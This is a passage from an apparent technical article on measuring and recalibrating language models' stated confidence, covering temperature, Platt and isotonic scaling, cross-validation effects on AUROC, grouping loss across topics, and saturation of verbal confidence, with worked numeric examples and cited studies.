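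A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that accuracy rises with confidence throughout the range, because AUROC is an average over all pairs of right and wrong answers. If model A stated 0.95 for its least accurate group and 0.80 for its middle group, its AUROC would still be 0.70. The best order-preserving mapping would assign both groups 0.40, for a Brier score of 0.180, while a free relabelling would reach 0.168. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) states that its calibration methods keep the ranking of answers, so they work only if accuracy already tends to rise with confidence. A reliability diagram will usually show whether it does.

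A low ECE after recalibration isn't evidence that the model had a good signal. Shen asked eleven open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for their confidence on two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA. A mapping fitted on 200 labelled questions reduced ECE on the remaining questions in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and question set. For the smallest Gemma 3 model on the science questions, recalibration turned something like model D into something like model B: ECE fell from 0.687 to 0.030, but the AUROC was only 0.516, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

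### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability c are

$$\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The log-odds are 0 at c = 0.5, 2.94 at 0.95 and −2.94 at 0.05. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds back into a probability.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number T:

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right)$$

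A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. With T = 2, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.05 becomes 0.19. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope and adds an intercept:

$$c' = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T. Some papers apply the Platt formula to c instead of to its log-odds, which gives a differently shaped curve.

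The evaluator usually fits either mapping by choosing the parameters that give the lowest logarithmic score on questions with known answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this problem is convex for temperature, so a search can't get stuck at a second-best value. But the questions have to include some that the model gets wrong. If its top answer is always right, the score keeps improving as the temperature falls towards zero, and the fit makes the model more and more confident.

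Temperature scaling assumes that the true log-odds are proportional to the reported ones, so a reported 50% must already be correct. That may be reasonable for token probabilities that are simply too extreme. It is a much stronger assumption for stated confidence, since a model may never state less than 80% even on questions it usually gets wrong. Platt scaling assumes only that the true log-odds are a straight-line function of the reported ones.

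Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used the slope to test calibration in 1958. In Cox's reading, a slope above 1 means the original probabilities have the right pattern but vary too little, and a slope below 1 means they vary too much.

A stated 100% causes trouble for both methods because its log-odds are infinite. The evaluator has to replace it with a value such as 0.99 or 0.999 (log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9), and the choice affects the fit. Brom and Weigang found that, for the same reason, no temperature could change Jev's rounded 1.00s, and they evaluated the model without recalibrating it.

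### Repairing model A

The table shows the best fit of each kind for model A, using its exact group accuracies of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Mapping | 0.99 becomes | 0.95 becomes | 0.80 becomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.336 | 0.324 | 0.80 |
| Temperature, T = 4.4 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.204 | 0.217 | 0.80 |
| Platt, a = 1.14, b = −3.21 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.80 |
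| Isotonic regression | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.80 |

Temperature scaling fails because all three stated confidences are above 0.5. Dividing positive log-odds by a positive temperature leaves them positive, so no temperature can lower 0.95 to 0.5 or 0.80 to 0.2. Raising the temperature further would bring the least accurate group's confidence closer to 0.5, but it would also lower the most accurate group's confidence, which should be 0.9. No temperature gets the ECE below 0.20.

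Platt scaling removes nearly all the error. For the middle group, 1.14 × 2.94 − 3.21 ≈ 0.15, and the sigmoid of that is 0.54. A small error remains because the three points don't quite lie on a straight line in log-odds. Isotonic regression needs only the order of the groups, so it recovers their accuracies exactly.

The two fitted slopes also lead to opposite diagnoses. The temperature of 4.4 corresponds to a slope of 0.23, which in Cox's interpretation means that A's confidence varies far too much. When the fit includes an intercept, the slope is 1.14, so A's confidence actually varies slightly too little. The main problem is that all of A's stated confidences are too high, which temperature scaling cannot represent.

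The same limitation affects real models. Shen proves that if every stated confidence is above 0.5 and accuracy is below 0.5, the ECE after temperature scaling must exceed 0.5 minus the accuracy. The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276. The best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283, while Platt scaling gave 0.060. In eight of the 22 combinations, the temperature search reached its upper limit of 100. In the other 14, the two methods often had similar ECEs, and temperature scaling had the lower ECE in five of them, by at most 0.02.

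*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports similar results for stated confidence, with mappings fitted on half the questions and tested on the other half. For a small Llama model on PopQA, a set of factual questions, ECE was 0.568 before recalibration, 0.302 after temperature scaling and 0.008 after Platt scaling. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression or histogram binning changed ECE by at most 0.03, but replacing it with temperature scaling raised ECE by up to 0.18.

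These repairs can reduce calibration error much more than a better prompt can. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about medical images. On open-ended questions, the average ECE of their stated confidence fell from 0.419 to 0.042 with Platt scaling and to 0.035 with isotonic regression. A prompting strategy from the same study lowered it only to 0.356.

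### Three or more answer options

Temperature scaling can also act on all the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. Mattei and Loureiro note that this amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and then dividing by the total, so that they sum to 1. Confidence can then cross 0.5, because very high temperatures push the top answer's probability towards 1/K with K options, or 0.25 with four. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

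But with three or more options, the order of confidence *across questions* can change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with two questions and three options each:

| Question | Original probabilities | Top answer at T = 1 | Top answer at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 2 | 0.512, 0.463, 0.025 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

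At T = 3, the evaluator takes the cube root of each probability and divides the largest root by the sum of the roots. For question 1, the roots are 0.832, 0.596 and 0.596, which gives a confidence of 0.411. For question 2, they are 0.800, 0.774 and 0.294, which gives 0.428. Question 1 had the higher confidence before scaling but now has the lower. If its answer is right and the answer to question 2 is wrong, this pair now lowers AUROC.

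The reversal happens because the top answer's probability depends on more than one other option. At low temperatures, it depends mostly on the gap to the runner-up, which is small in question 2. At high temperatures, it depends on how far the top answer is above the average option in log-probability, and question 2's very unlikely third option lowers that average. With only two options, there is one gap, so no reversal can occur.

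*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* predicts that such reversals will matter for very few inputs in practice. An evaluator can rule them out by taking the top probability and then applying a strictly increasing mapping to that number alone.

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether one variable directly causes another and rescaled the saved scores for the only two options, "Yes" and "No". Higher temperatures lowered the ECE and Brier score of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, while a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model changed less. AUROC stayed nearly the same for both. It would not have changed at all in exact arithmetic, but many of the original confidences were so close to 1 that the computer may have stored different values as equal, which could account for small changes.

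### When a fitted mapping lowers AUROC

Isotonic regression is only non-decreasing, so it can change AUROC by creating ties. On the data used for fitting, AUROC never falls. In the six-answer example from the last section, it rises from 0.75 to 0.875 because pooling turns two wrongly ordered pairs into ties. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes the general result that the pooled scores trace the concave hull of the original ROC curve, which never lies below that curve. Because the pooling is based on the observed outcomes, the improvement may not carry over to new questions.

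The ties can destroy useful distinctions on new questions. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression reduced the number of confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases, while Platt scaling kept every level.

A single Platt mapping with a positive slope leaves AUROC unchanged. If the fitted slope is negative, the mapping reverses the order of the confidence scores, which can lower AUROC. This is a risk when confidence carries almost no information, because the true slope is then close to zero and sampling error can make the fitted slope negative.

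In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) call a loss of AUROC "an inherent cost of recalibrating overconfident models". Their method, SECL, retrains a small part of a model during use, without needing correct answers, to move its stated confidence towards a version of P(True) that compares the answer with alternatives. For comparison, they also recalibrated stated confidence with labelled data, using 2,000 questions on mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. They split the questions into five parts and recalibrated each part with a mapping fitted on the other four (five-fold cross-validation).

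The table gives each measure for the original stated confidence, after temperature scaling, and after Platt scaling. The last column is the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170, 0.047, 0.021 | 0.510, 0.504, 0.481 | 0.292, 0.250, 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256, 0.047, 0.035 | 0.558, 0.550, 0.550 | 0.314, 0.249, 0.250 | 0.250 |
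| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251, 0.047, 0.052 | 0.600, 0.583, 0.585 | 0.275, 0.215, 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225, 0.080, 0.063 | 0.684, 0.681, 0.677 | 0.258, 0.213, 0.206 | 0.229 |

AUROC fell in every case, usually by less than 0.02. A single strictly increasing mapping would have left AUROC unchanged, so the loss is not inherent to recalibration. But cross-validation produces five mappings, one for each fold, so pooling the results can change the order of answers from different folds.

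A small example shows how this lowers AUROC. Suppose a model always states 0.95, and its answers fall into two folds of 100, with 60 right in the first and 50 right in the second. The evaluator replaces the stated confidence in each fold with the other fold's accuracy, which gives 0.50 in the first and 0.60 in the second. The fold with more right answers now has the lower confidence, so AUROC is 0.45 in the pooled data, although it is 0.5 within each fold.

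Medical statisticians know well that scores from different folds may not be comparable, and *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* explains why. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, AUROC on data with no signal averaged 0.50 when every fold had the same share of each class, but fell below 0.45 when the shares could not be matched exactly.

This effect probably explains at least some of the losses in the table. A negative slope in some folds may also have contributed to the 0.481 for the smaller Llama model, whose original AUROC was barely above 0.5. The pooled figures can't separate the two causes. Computing AUROC within each fold and averaging the results would avoid comparing different mappings.

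Hedna and colleagues also object that recalibration destroyed information by squeezing the smaller Llama model's confidence into a narrow range, from 0.56 to 0.61 with Platt scaling. But that confidence contained hardly any information to begin with. After Platt scaling, its Brier score equalled that of the constant, and a narrow range around the overall accuracy is the right report for a signal that weak. The larger Llama model's confidence was more informative. After recalibration, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.75 and clearly beat the constant.

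SECL's own effects on AUROC were larger, ranging from a gain of 0.077 for the smaller Llama model to a loss of 0.079 for Phi. SECL changes the model's weights, so it can change which answers receive higher confidence, and a change of scale can't explain its losses.

### New questions and new domains

The first test of a fitted mapping uses new questions of the same kind. Most of the results above come from such tests, and they suggest that a few hundred labelled answers are often enough to fit the mapping. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 examples on mathematics questions, though the number needed depended on the questions' difficulty.

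A mapping fitted in one domain may fail in another. Suppose model A answers questions on a new subject and states the same three confidence levels equally often, but its accuracies at those levels are now 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The mapping that was exact on the old questions has an ECE of 0.18 on the new ones. The confidence is still informative, with an AUROC of 0.76 with or without the mapping, and a mapping fitted on the new subject would repair the calibration.

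In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on four preference-trained models. They measured ECE on multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, medicine and general knowledge. They fitted one temperature on other questions from the same collection and another on Alpaca, a general question-answering data set.

| Model | No scaling | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
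|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The transferred temperature made calibration worse for two models and helped Mistral only a little, but for OLMo it worked about as well as the local one. The comparison changes both the subject matter and the answer format, so either change could have caused the failures.

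In Shen's experiments, the best temperature varied widely even though the format stayed the same. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. For a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, it was 3.24 and 57.8. The models' median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both sets, but their accuracy was much lower on TruthfulQA, so the same stated confidence corresponded to different accuracy on the two sets.

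Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other, as Ma and colleagues found across data sets and models. This may be because a mapping fitted on questions with a wide range of confidence can handle a narrower range elsewhere, but one fitted on the narrow range has to extrapolate.

A failed transfer doesn't show that the model is ignorant about the new domain, because new labels may restore calibration. AUROC in the new domain has to be measured separately. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates confidence for models whose internals are inaccessible, tested its estimates on domains it had not been trained on. Fitting a Platt mapping to about 100 labelled answers cut ECE in those domains from 0.271 to 0.050. AUROC was lower than in a test on unseen models, and recalibration did not restore it.

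## Distortions that differ between kinds of question

When a batch of questions mixes subjects that need different mappings, using a single mapping for all of them can make the model's confidence look less informative than it is.

### Two topics on two scales

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of questions on topics X and Y. In each topic, half of its answers have a 0.8 chance of being right and the other half have a 0.4 chance. The model's confidence distinguishes the two halves in both topics, but it runs 0.2 higher on topic X:

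| Topic | True chance | Stated confidence | After one shared mapping | After a mapping per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| X | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A shared mapping has to assign the same corrected confidence to every answer stated at 0.7. Half of those answers are good ones from topic Y and half are poor ones from topic X, so the best corrected value is 0.6, and the Brier score across all answers is 0.22. A separate mapping for each topic recovers the true chances of being correct and scores 0.20. Always stating the overall accuracy, 0.60, would score 0.24. Resolution, the improvement over that baseline, is therefore 0.04 with separate mappings and 0.02 with a shared one, so pooling the topics hides half of it. AUROC is 0.71 with separate mappings and 0.66 with a shared one.

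A reliability diagram would not show this. After the shared mapping, the model's errors on the two topics cancel, so it is perfectly calibrated on the whole batch.

The missing 0.02 is grouping loss. For the Brier score, this is the average squared difference between an answer's true chance of being right and the average true chance among answers with the same stated confidence. Only the answers with a stated confidence of 0.7 contribute. Their true chances each differ by 0.2 from their average of 0.6, and they make up half the batch, so the grouping loss is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02.

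### Kull and Flach's four terms

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, split a score into four parts, one of which is grouping loss. Let p be an answer's stated confidence, a the accuracy of all answers with that confidence, and q the answer's true chance of being right. Let p′ be the stated confidence after adding whatever constant makes its average equal the overall accuracy. Writing E for the average over all answers, the Brier score is

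$$\underbrace{\mathrm{E}(p-p')^2}_{\text{adjustment}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}(p'-a)^2}_{\text{remaining calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}(a-q)^2}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\,q(1-q)}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The adjustment term and the remaining calibration term add up to Murphy's miscalibration term. The other two add up to his uncertainty term minus his resolution term, so grouping loss is resolution that the stated number could have had but lacks.

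| Model | Adjustment | Remaining calibration | Grouping | Irreducible | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics X and Y | 0.010 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.230 |
| Model A | 0.113 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.324 |
| Model C | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.168 | 0.3625 |

Adjustment loss is the easiest to remove, because the evaluator only needs to know the model's overall accuracy, not which answers were right. Most of model A's miscalibration is adjustment loss. The right correction depends on the score. Adding a constant to the probabilities so that average confidence matches overall accuracy never makes the Brier score worse. The logarithmic score instead requires reweighting the probabilities, which for a right-or-wrong outcome means adding a constant to the log-odds. In an eight-item example, Kull and Flach show that adding a constant to the probabilities worsens one model's logarithmic score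 from 0.717 to 0.732.

### Estimating grouping loss without the true chances

With real data, nobody knows the true chance that a single answer is correct. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux showed in *Beyond Calibration* (2022) that an evaluator can still put a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing the inputs into regions.

The method first sorts the items into bins by confidence. Within each bin, it fits a decision tree on half of the data, using the values in the network's second-to-last layer to split the items into regions with different accuracies. It then measures each region's accuracy on the other half. If a bin consists of two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the variance between the regions is 0.01. By the law of total variance, the bin's grouping loss is this variance plus the average variance of the true chances inside the regions. The second part is unknown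 but can't be negative, so the grouping loss is at least 0.01.

Two corrections keep the estimate from being too high. Regions differ by chance in a finite sample, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract the variance they would expect from sampling error. With 50 items in each region, this lowers the estimate from 0.01 to 0.008. They also subtract the variance from grouping different confidence levels in the same bin. For a calibrated model and 15 equal-width bins, the second correction is at most 0.001.

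They applied the method to image classifiers and to BART, a language model that judged whether a topic label fitted a question. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects, while the networks had learned from the ordinary ImageNet pictures. The table gives estimates before and after isotonic regression:

| Model and test data | Calibration loss | Grouping loss, at least |
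|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ordinary ImageNet | 0.028, then 0.000 | 0.002, then 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 0.017, then 0.000 | 0.036, then 0.039 |
| ViT L-16, ImageNet-R | 0.096, then 0.000 | 0.044, then 0.043 |
| BART, topics seen in training | 0.026, then 0.000 | 0.000, then 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 0.091, then 0.000 | 0.015, then 0.015 |

Recalibration removed the calibration loss but left the grouping loss roughly unchanged, because no mapping of confidence scores can separate answers that have the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the grouping loss increases if the mapping also merges scores that had different accuracies.

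Grouping loss was substantial mainly on data unlike the training data. A low estimate is only weak evidence that grouping loss is absent, because the tree may have missed the regions where it occurs. Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, have since developed estimators that use samples more efficiently.

### Grouping loss in language models

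Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied the idea to models that generate text. Using about 29,000 facts from YAGO, a database of general knowledge, they asked early open models from the LLaMA and Mistral families when a person was born, who founded a business or who composed a piece of music. They measured confidence either as a stated probability or by a form of sampling agreement, in which a second model checks whether repeated answers contradict the main one.

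Mistral-7B's sampling agreement looked well calibrated overall on questions about birth dates. But when Chen and colleagues separated the questions by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for American and French people and very poor for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. Models also tended to be more overconfident about obscure people than about famous ones.

To repair this, they used a decision tree to sort the questions into eight groups according to the model's internal representation of each question. They fitted an isotonic mapping for each group on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Their Brier score counts the squared error for both "right" and "wrong", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used so far. The table shows three of the larger gains:

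| Model, signal and question | Brier score: original, one mapping, eight mappings | Grouping loss: original, one mapping, eight mappings |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, stated confidence, composers | 1.285, 0.341, 0.266 | 0.096, 0.091, 0.009 |
| LLaMA-7B, sampling agreement, composers | 0.587, 0.339, 0.271 | 0.047, 0.088, 0.009 |
| LLaMA-13B, sampling agreement, birth dates | 0.645, 0.310, 0.266 | 0.030, 0.040, 0.002 |

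Using eight mappings gave a better Brier score than using one in all 17 combinations tested, by 0.0004 to 0.075. The fall in grouping loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same kind of tree both measured the loss and chose the groups for the repair. The Brier scores don't have this problem. On open-ended questions, such as why the sky is blue, the advantage disappeared.

The estimated grouping loss for Mistral-7B's sampling agreement on birth dates was only 0.002, despite the large differences between nationalities. This may be because the badly calibrated groups were small. If the confidence scores for 2% of answers are off by 0.3, they add only 0.0018 to the average squared error, even though the score for each of those answers is badly misleading.

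The format of a question can also distort a model's confidence. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that *Laya*, a model that makes decisions of several fixed types, was 22 percentage points overconfident when choosing among eleven or more options and 5 points underconfident with three to five. Refitting the confidence scale separately for each type cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) across types from 0.143 to 0.073. With a target error rate of 10%, it also raised the share of decisions a user could accept from 6.9% to 46.3%. Keeping the original confidences and choosing a separate cut-off for each type worked nearly as well, at 45.4%. The original confidences were therefore already useful within each type, and the main problem was that they weren't comparable between types.

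Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of grouping loss in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* The model gives every answer 0.8 confidence and 80% are right, but the wrong ones are exactly those where it confuses minutes with hours. ECE is zero, and the whole Brier score of 0.16 is grouping loss. Dey and colleagues also name a further loss, the *pooling gap*, which arises when accuracy falls somewhere as confidence rises and the evaluator requires an order-preserving mapping. The reordered version of model A in the last section had a pooling gap of 0.012, the difference between 0.180 and 0.168.

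One study of four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters measured how much information about correctness is missing from the probability a model gives its chosen answer. It compared two predictors of correctness. The first used the probabilities of all the answer options, the option chosen and the model's hidden states. The second used only the chosen answer's probability, through the best order-preserving function that could be fitted to the first predictor's predictions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the first predictor had a lower (better) Brier score for all four models, by 0.012 to 0.017. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the difference was clear for only one model.

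Part of the gain came from inputs other than hidden states. Hidden states clearly improved on the option probabilities and the chosen option in only two of eight comparisons. On a yes-or-no question, those other inputs add only whether the model answered yes or no, so part of the gain on BoolQ may come from the two answers having different scales.

### Knowing the topic without knowing which answers are right

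Pooling topics can also make confidence look more informative than it is within any one topic. Suppose a model answers 500 geography questions, 90% of them correctly, and 500 chemistry questions, 30% of them correctly. It states a confidence of 0.9 for every geography answer and 0.3 for every chemistry answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its pooled AUROC is 0.81, slightly above model A's 0.80. But its confidence never changes within a topic, so its AUROC within each topic is 0.5.

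The pooled figure is high because most pairs compare answers from different topics. In 157,500 of the 240,000 pairs, the right answer is about geography and the wrong one about chemistry, so the right one has higher confidence. The order is reversed in only 7,500 pairs. In each of the remaining 75,000, both answers are on the same topic and have equal confidence.

This model's stated confidence shows which topic is hard for it, but not which answers within that topic are wrong. It would help someone with a mixture of questions decide to check the chemistry answers. A chemist who asks only about chemistry would see 0.3 every time and could not tell which answers to keep.

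In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) looked for such differences in the stated confidence of 33 models, using 1,500 multiple-choice questions in six subject areas from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied and professional subjects (95% interval 0.794 to 0.960) and 0.485 on natural science (0.470 to 0.497). The two intervals are far apart, although the model completed only 981 of the questions.

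Most results for single models are much less certain. The median number of errors per model and subject area was 20, and GLM-5's AUROC of 0.818 in the humanities is based on only three errors. When Cacioli split the questions in half, a model's pattern across subjects in one half correlated only weakly with its pattern in the other (median 0.16). The subject areas may also be the wrong way to group the questions, since subjects in the same area were no more alike than subjects in different ones.

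Averages over all the models are more reliable. On average, stated confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects (mean AUROC 0.750) and least informative on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). The applied subjects had the lowest average accuracy of the six areas, so easier questions don't explain their higher AUROC.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) computes each measure separately in six domains and then averages the results, so that poor calibration in hard domains isn't obscured by results from easy ones. An AUROC averaged this way doesn't measure whether a model is less confident in the domains it finds hard, so the geography and chemistry model would score 0.5. Reporting the pooled AUROC as well shows whether the confidence separates topics, answers within a topic, or both.

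### How fine the groups can be

The size of the grouping loss depends on what the evaluator counts as available information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, make this explicit by treating a confidence score as a compression of the input. They split a proper score into miscalibration, the information lost when the input is reduced to the confidence score, and the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the whole input. The information lost is the grouping loss under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, it is the mutual information between the input and the outcome, given the confidence score.

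The decomposition extends to a chain of levels, each containing all the information in the one before. For topics X and Y, the best possible Brier score is 0.24 with no information, 0.22 with the stated confidence, and 0.20 with both the confidence and the topic. The 0.20 is "irreducible" only for someone who knows just the confidence and the topic. Better information about the question might reduce it further.

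For factual questions, using finer groups can reduce the Brier score all the way to zero. The question and the answer together determine whether the answer is right, so an evaluator who puts every question in its own group can "recalibrate" the confidence in each answer to 0 or 1. This mapping is just an answer key, and it would work equally well for a model with no self-knowledge. A large grouping loss relative to very fine groups is therefore weak evidence about what the model knows.

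The source of the groups also matters. Suppose an evaluator can tell from a question's wording which of the three groups in the running example it belongs to. Separate mappings would lower model D's Brier score from 0.240 to 0.168, exactly as they would for model C, but D's improvement would come entirely from the evaluator's knowledge of the questions. Chen and colleagues drew their eight groups from the model's own representations, which makes it more plausible that the model had the information. But those representations also encode what the question is about, so the tree could have learned which subjects the model does badly on even if the model had no sense of this itself.

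In practice, the shortage of labelled answers is usually the first limit on the number of groups. Dividing 200 labelled answers into 20 groups leaves ten in each. Estimating even a single accuracy of 0.6 from ten answers adds 0.24 / 10 = 0.024 to the expected Brier score, more than the 0.02 improvement from using separate mappings for topics X and Y. Small groups can still be worthwhile when the distortions are large. For *Laya*, the improvement held up with ten labelled items per type. The rule for assigning questions to groups must also work on new questions whose answers haven't been checked.

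Groups may overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question about medical regulation, which belongs to both medicine and law. A separate mapping for each group would give the question two different probabilities. *Multicalibration* instead requires a single set of probabilities to be calibrated within every group at once. An algorithm can work towards this by repeatedly finding a group and confidence level where the average probability doesn't match the share of correct answers, and adjusting the probabilities there.

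To find out whether the model's confidence or the grouping deserves the credit, an evaluator can compare separate mappings with a simpler forecast that ignores the confidence and always states the accuracy of the question's group. The table gives the Brier scores for three cases:

| Model | One shared mapping | Group accuracy only | A mapping per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics X and Y | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
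| Geography and chemistry, states 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Geography and chemistry, always states 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Grouping questions by topic X or Y doesn't improve the score by itself, because accuracy is 0.6 on both topics, so the improvement from 0.24 to 0.20 comes entirely from the model's confidence. In the other two cases, the confidence adds nothing once the evaluator knows the topic. The model that states 0.9 and 0.3 does show which topic is harder, so one mapping shared by both topics is enough to reach 0.15. Always stating 0.95 gives no information, so that model's apparent improvement from 0.24 to 0.15 comes from the evaluator sorting the questions by topic.

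## Stated numbers that barely vary

Models C and D, which always state 95%, are extreme versions of a pattern found in real models. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 trivia questions and had them state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. This is saturation, a distortion that turns many different internal probabilities into the same stated number.

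### What saturation discards

If a model always states the same confidence, recalibration can only replace that number with the model's overall accuracy, as it did for models C and D. Partly saturated confidence can carry slightly more information. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and states 95% for 920 of its answers and 50% for the other 80. AUROC is highest if all 80 are wrong. The other 320 of the 400 wrong answers then tie with every right one, so AUROC can't exceed 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

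Cacioli's seven models scored between 0.53 and 0.68. A score in that range can come from a signal that is weak everywhere or from reliable warnings about a few answers. An evaluator can tell which only by checking the accuracy at each stated number.

The models' average stated confidence on a question had a rank correlation of 0.50 with its difficulty, and Cacioli argues from this that the models held more information than they reported. But because the average is computed from the stated numbers, the correlation shows that the rare low numbers tended to fall on hard questions. That is weak evidence that the network held any further information.

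Before calibrating a signal, Cacioli rejects it if it has fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% of its values are on the same side of 50%. All seven models failed this screen. The second rule is too strict because it treats overconfidence as saturation. Model A would fail it too, since its values of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 are all above 50%, yet its AUROC is 0.80 and Platt scaling corrects nearly all of its miscalibration.

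Changing the answer format didn't help. When Cacioli replaced the number with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", accuracy on the trivia questions fell below 5% in five of the seven models.

Using only a few numbers is less harmful than using one. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six larger models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. All six relied on a handful of round numbers, but their confidence still discriminated. Four of them were:

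| Model | Most common number | Share of answers with the three most common numbers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of answers) | 85% | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 0.74 | 0.17 |

Three numbers are enough if the model uses them for the right answers, as model A does. The most common number was still too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in only 79% of the cases where it stated 100. Asking instead for a number from 0 to 20 lowered ECE in all six models, for example from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2.

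An evaluator with access to token probabilities can check how much the rounding hides. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) calculated the score from the probability of every digit the model could have written, instead of just the digit it wrote. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5, the score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5 = 92 instead of 95.

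On four text-classification tasks, Qwen3-32B stated at most 12 different numbers per task, while the weighted scores took between 630 and 2,227 values. The weighted scores ranked answers only slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.670 compared with 0.661 for the stated numbers. But they gave users more thresholds to choose from. To reach 98% accuracy on a set of film-review sentences, users had to reject 39.7% of the answers with the stated numbers and 28.1% with the weighted scores.

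### A constant can look calibrated

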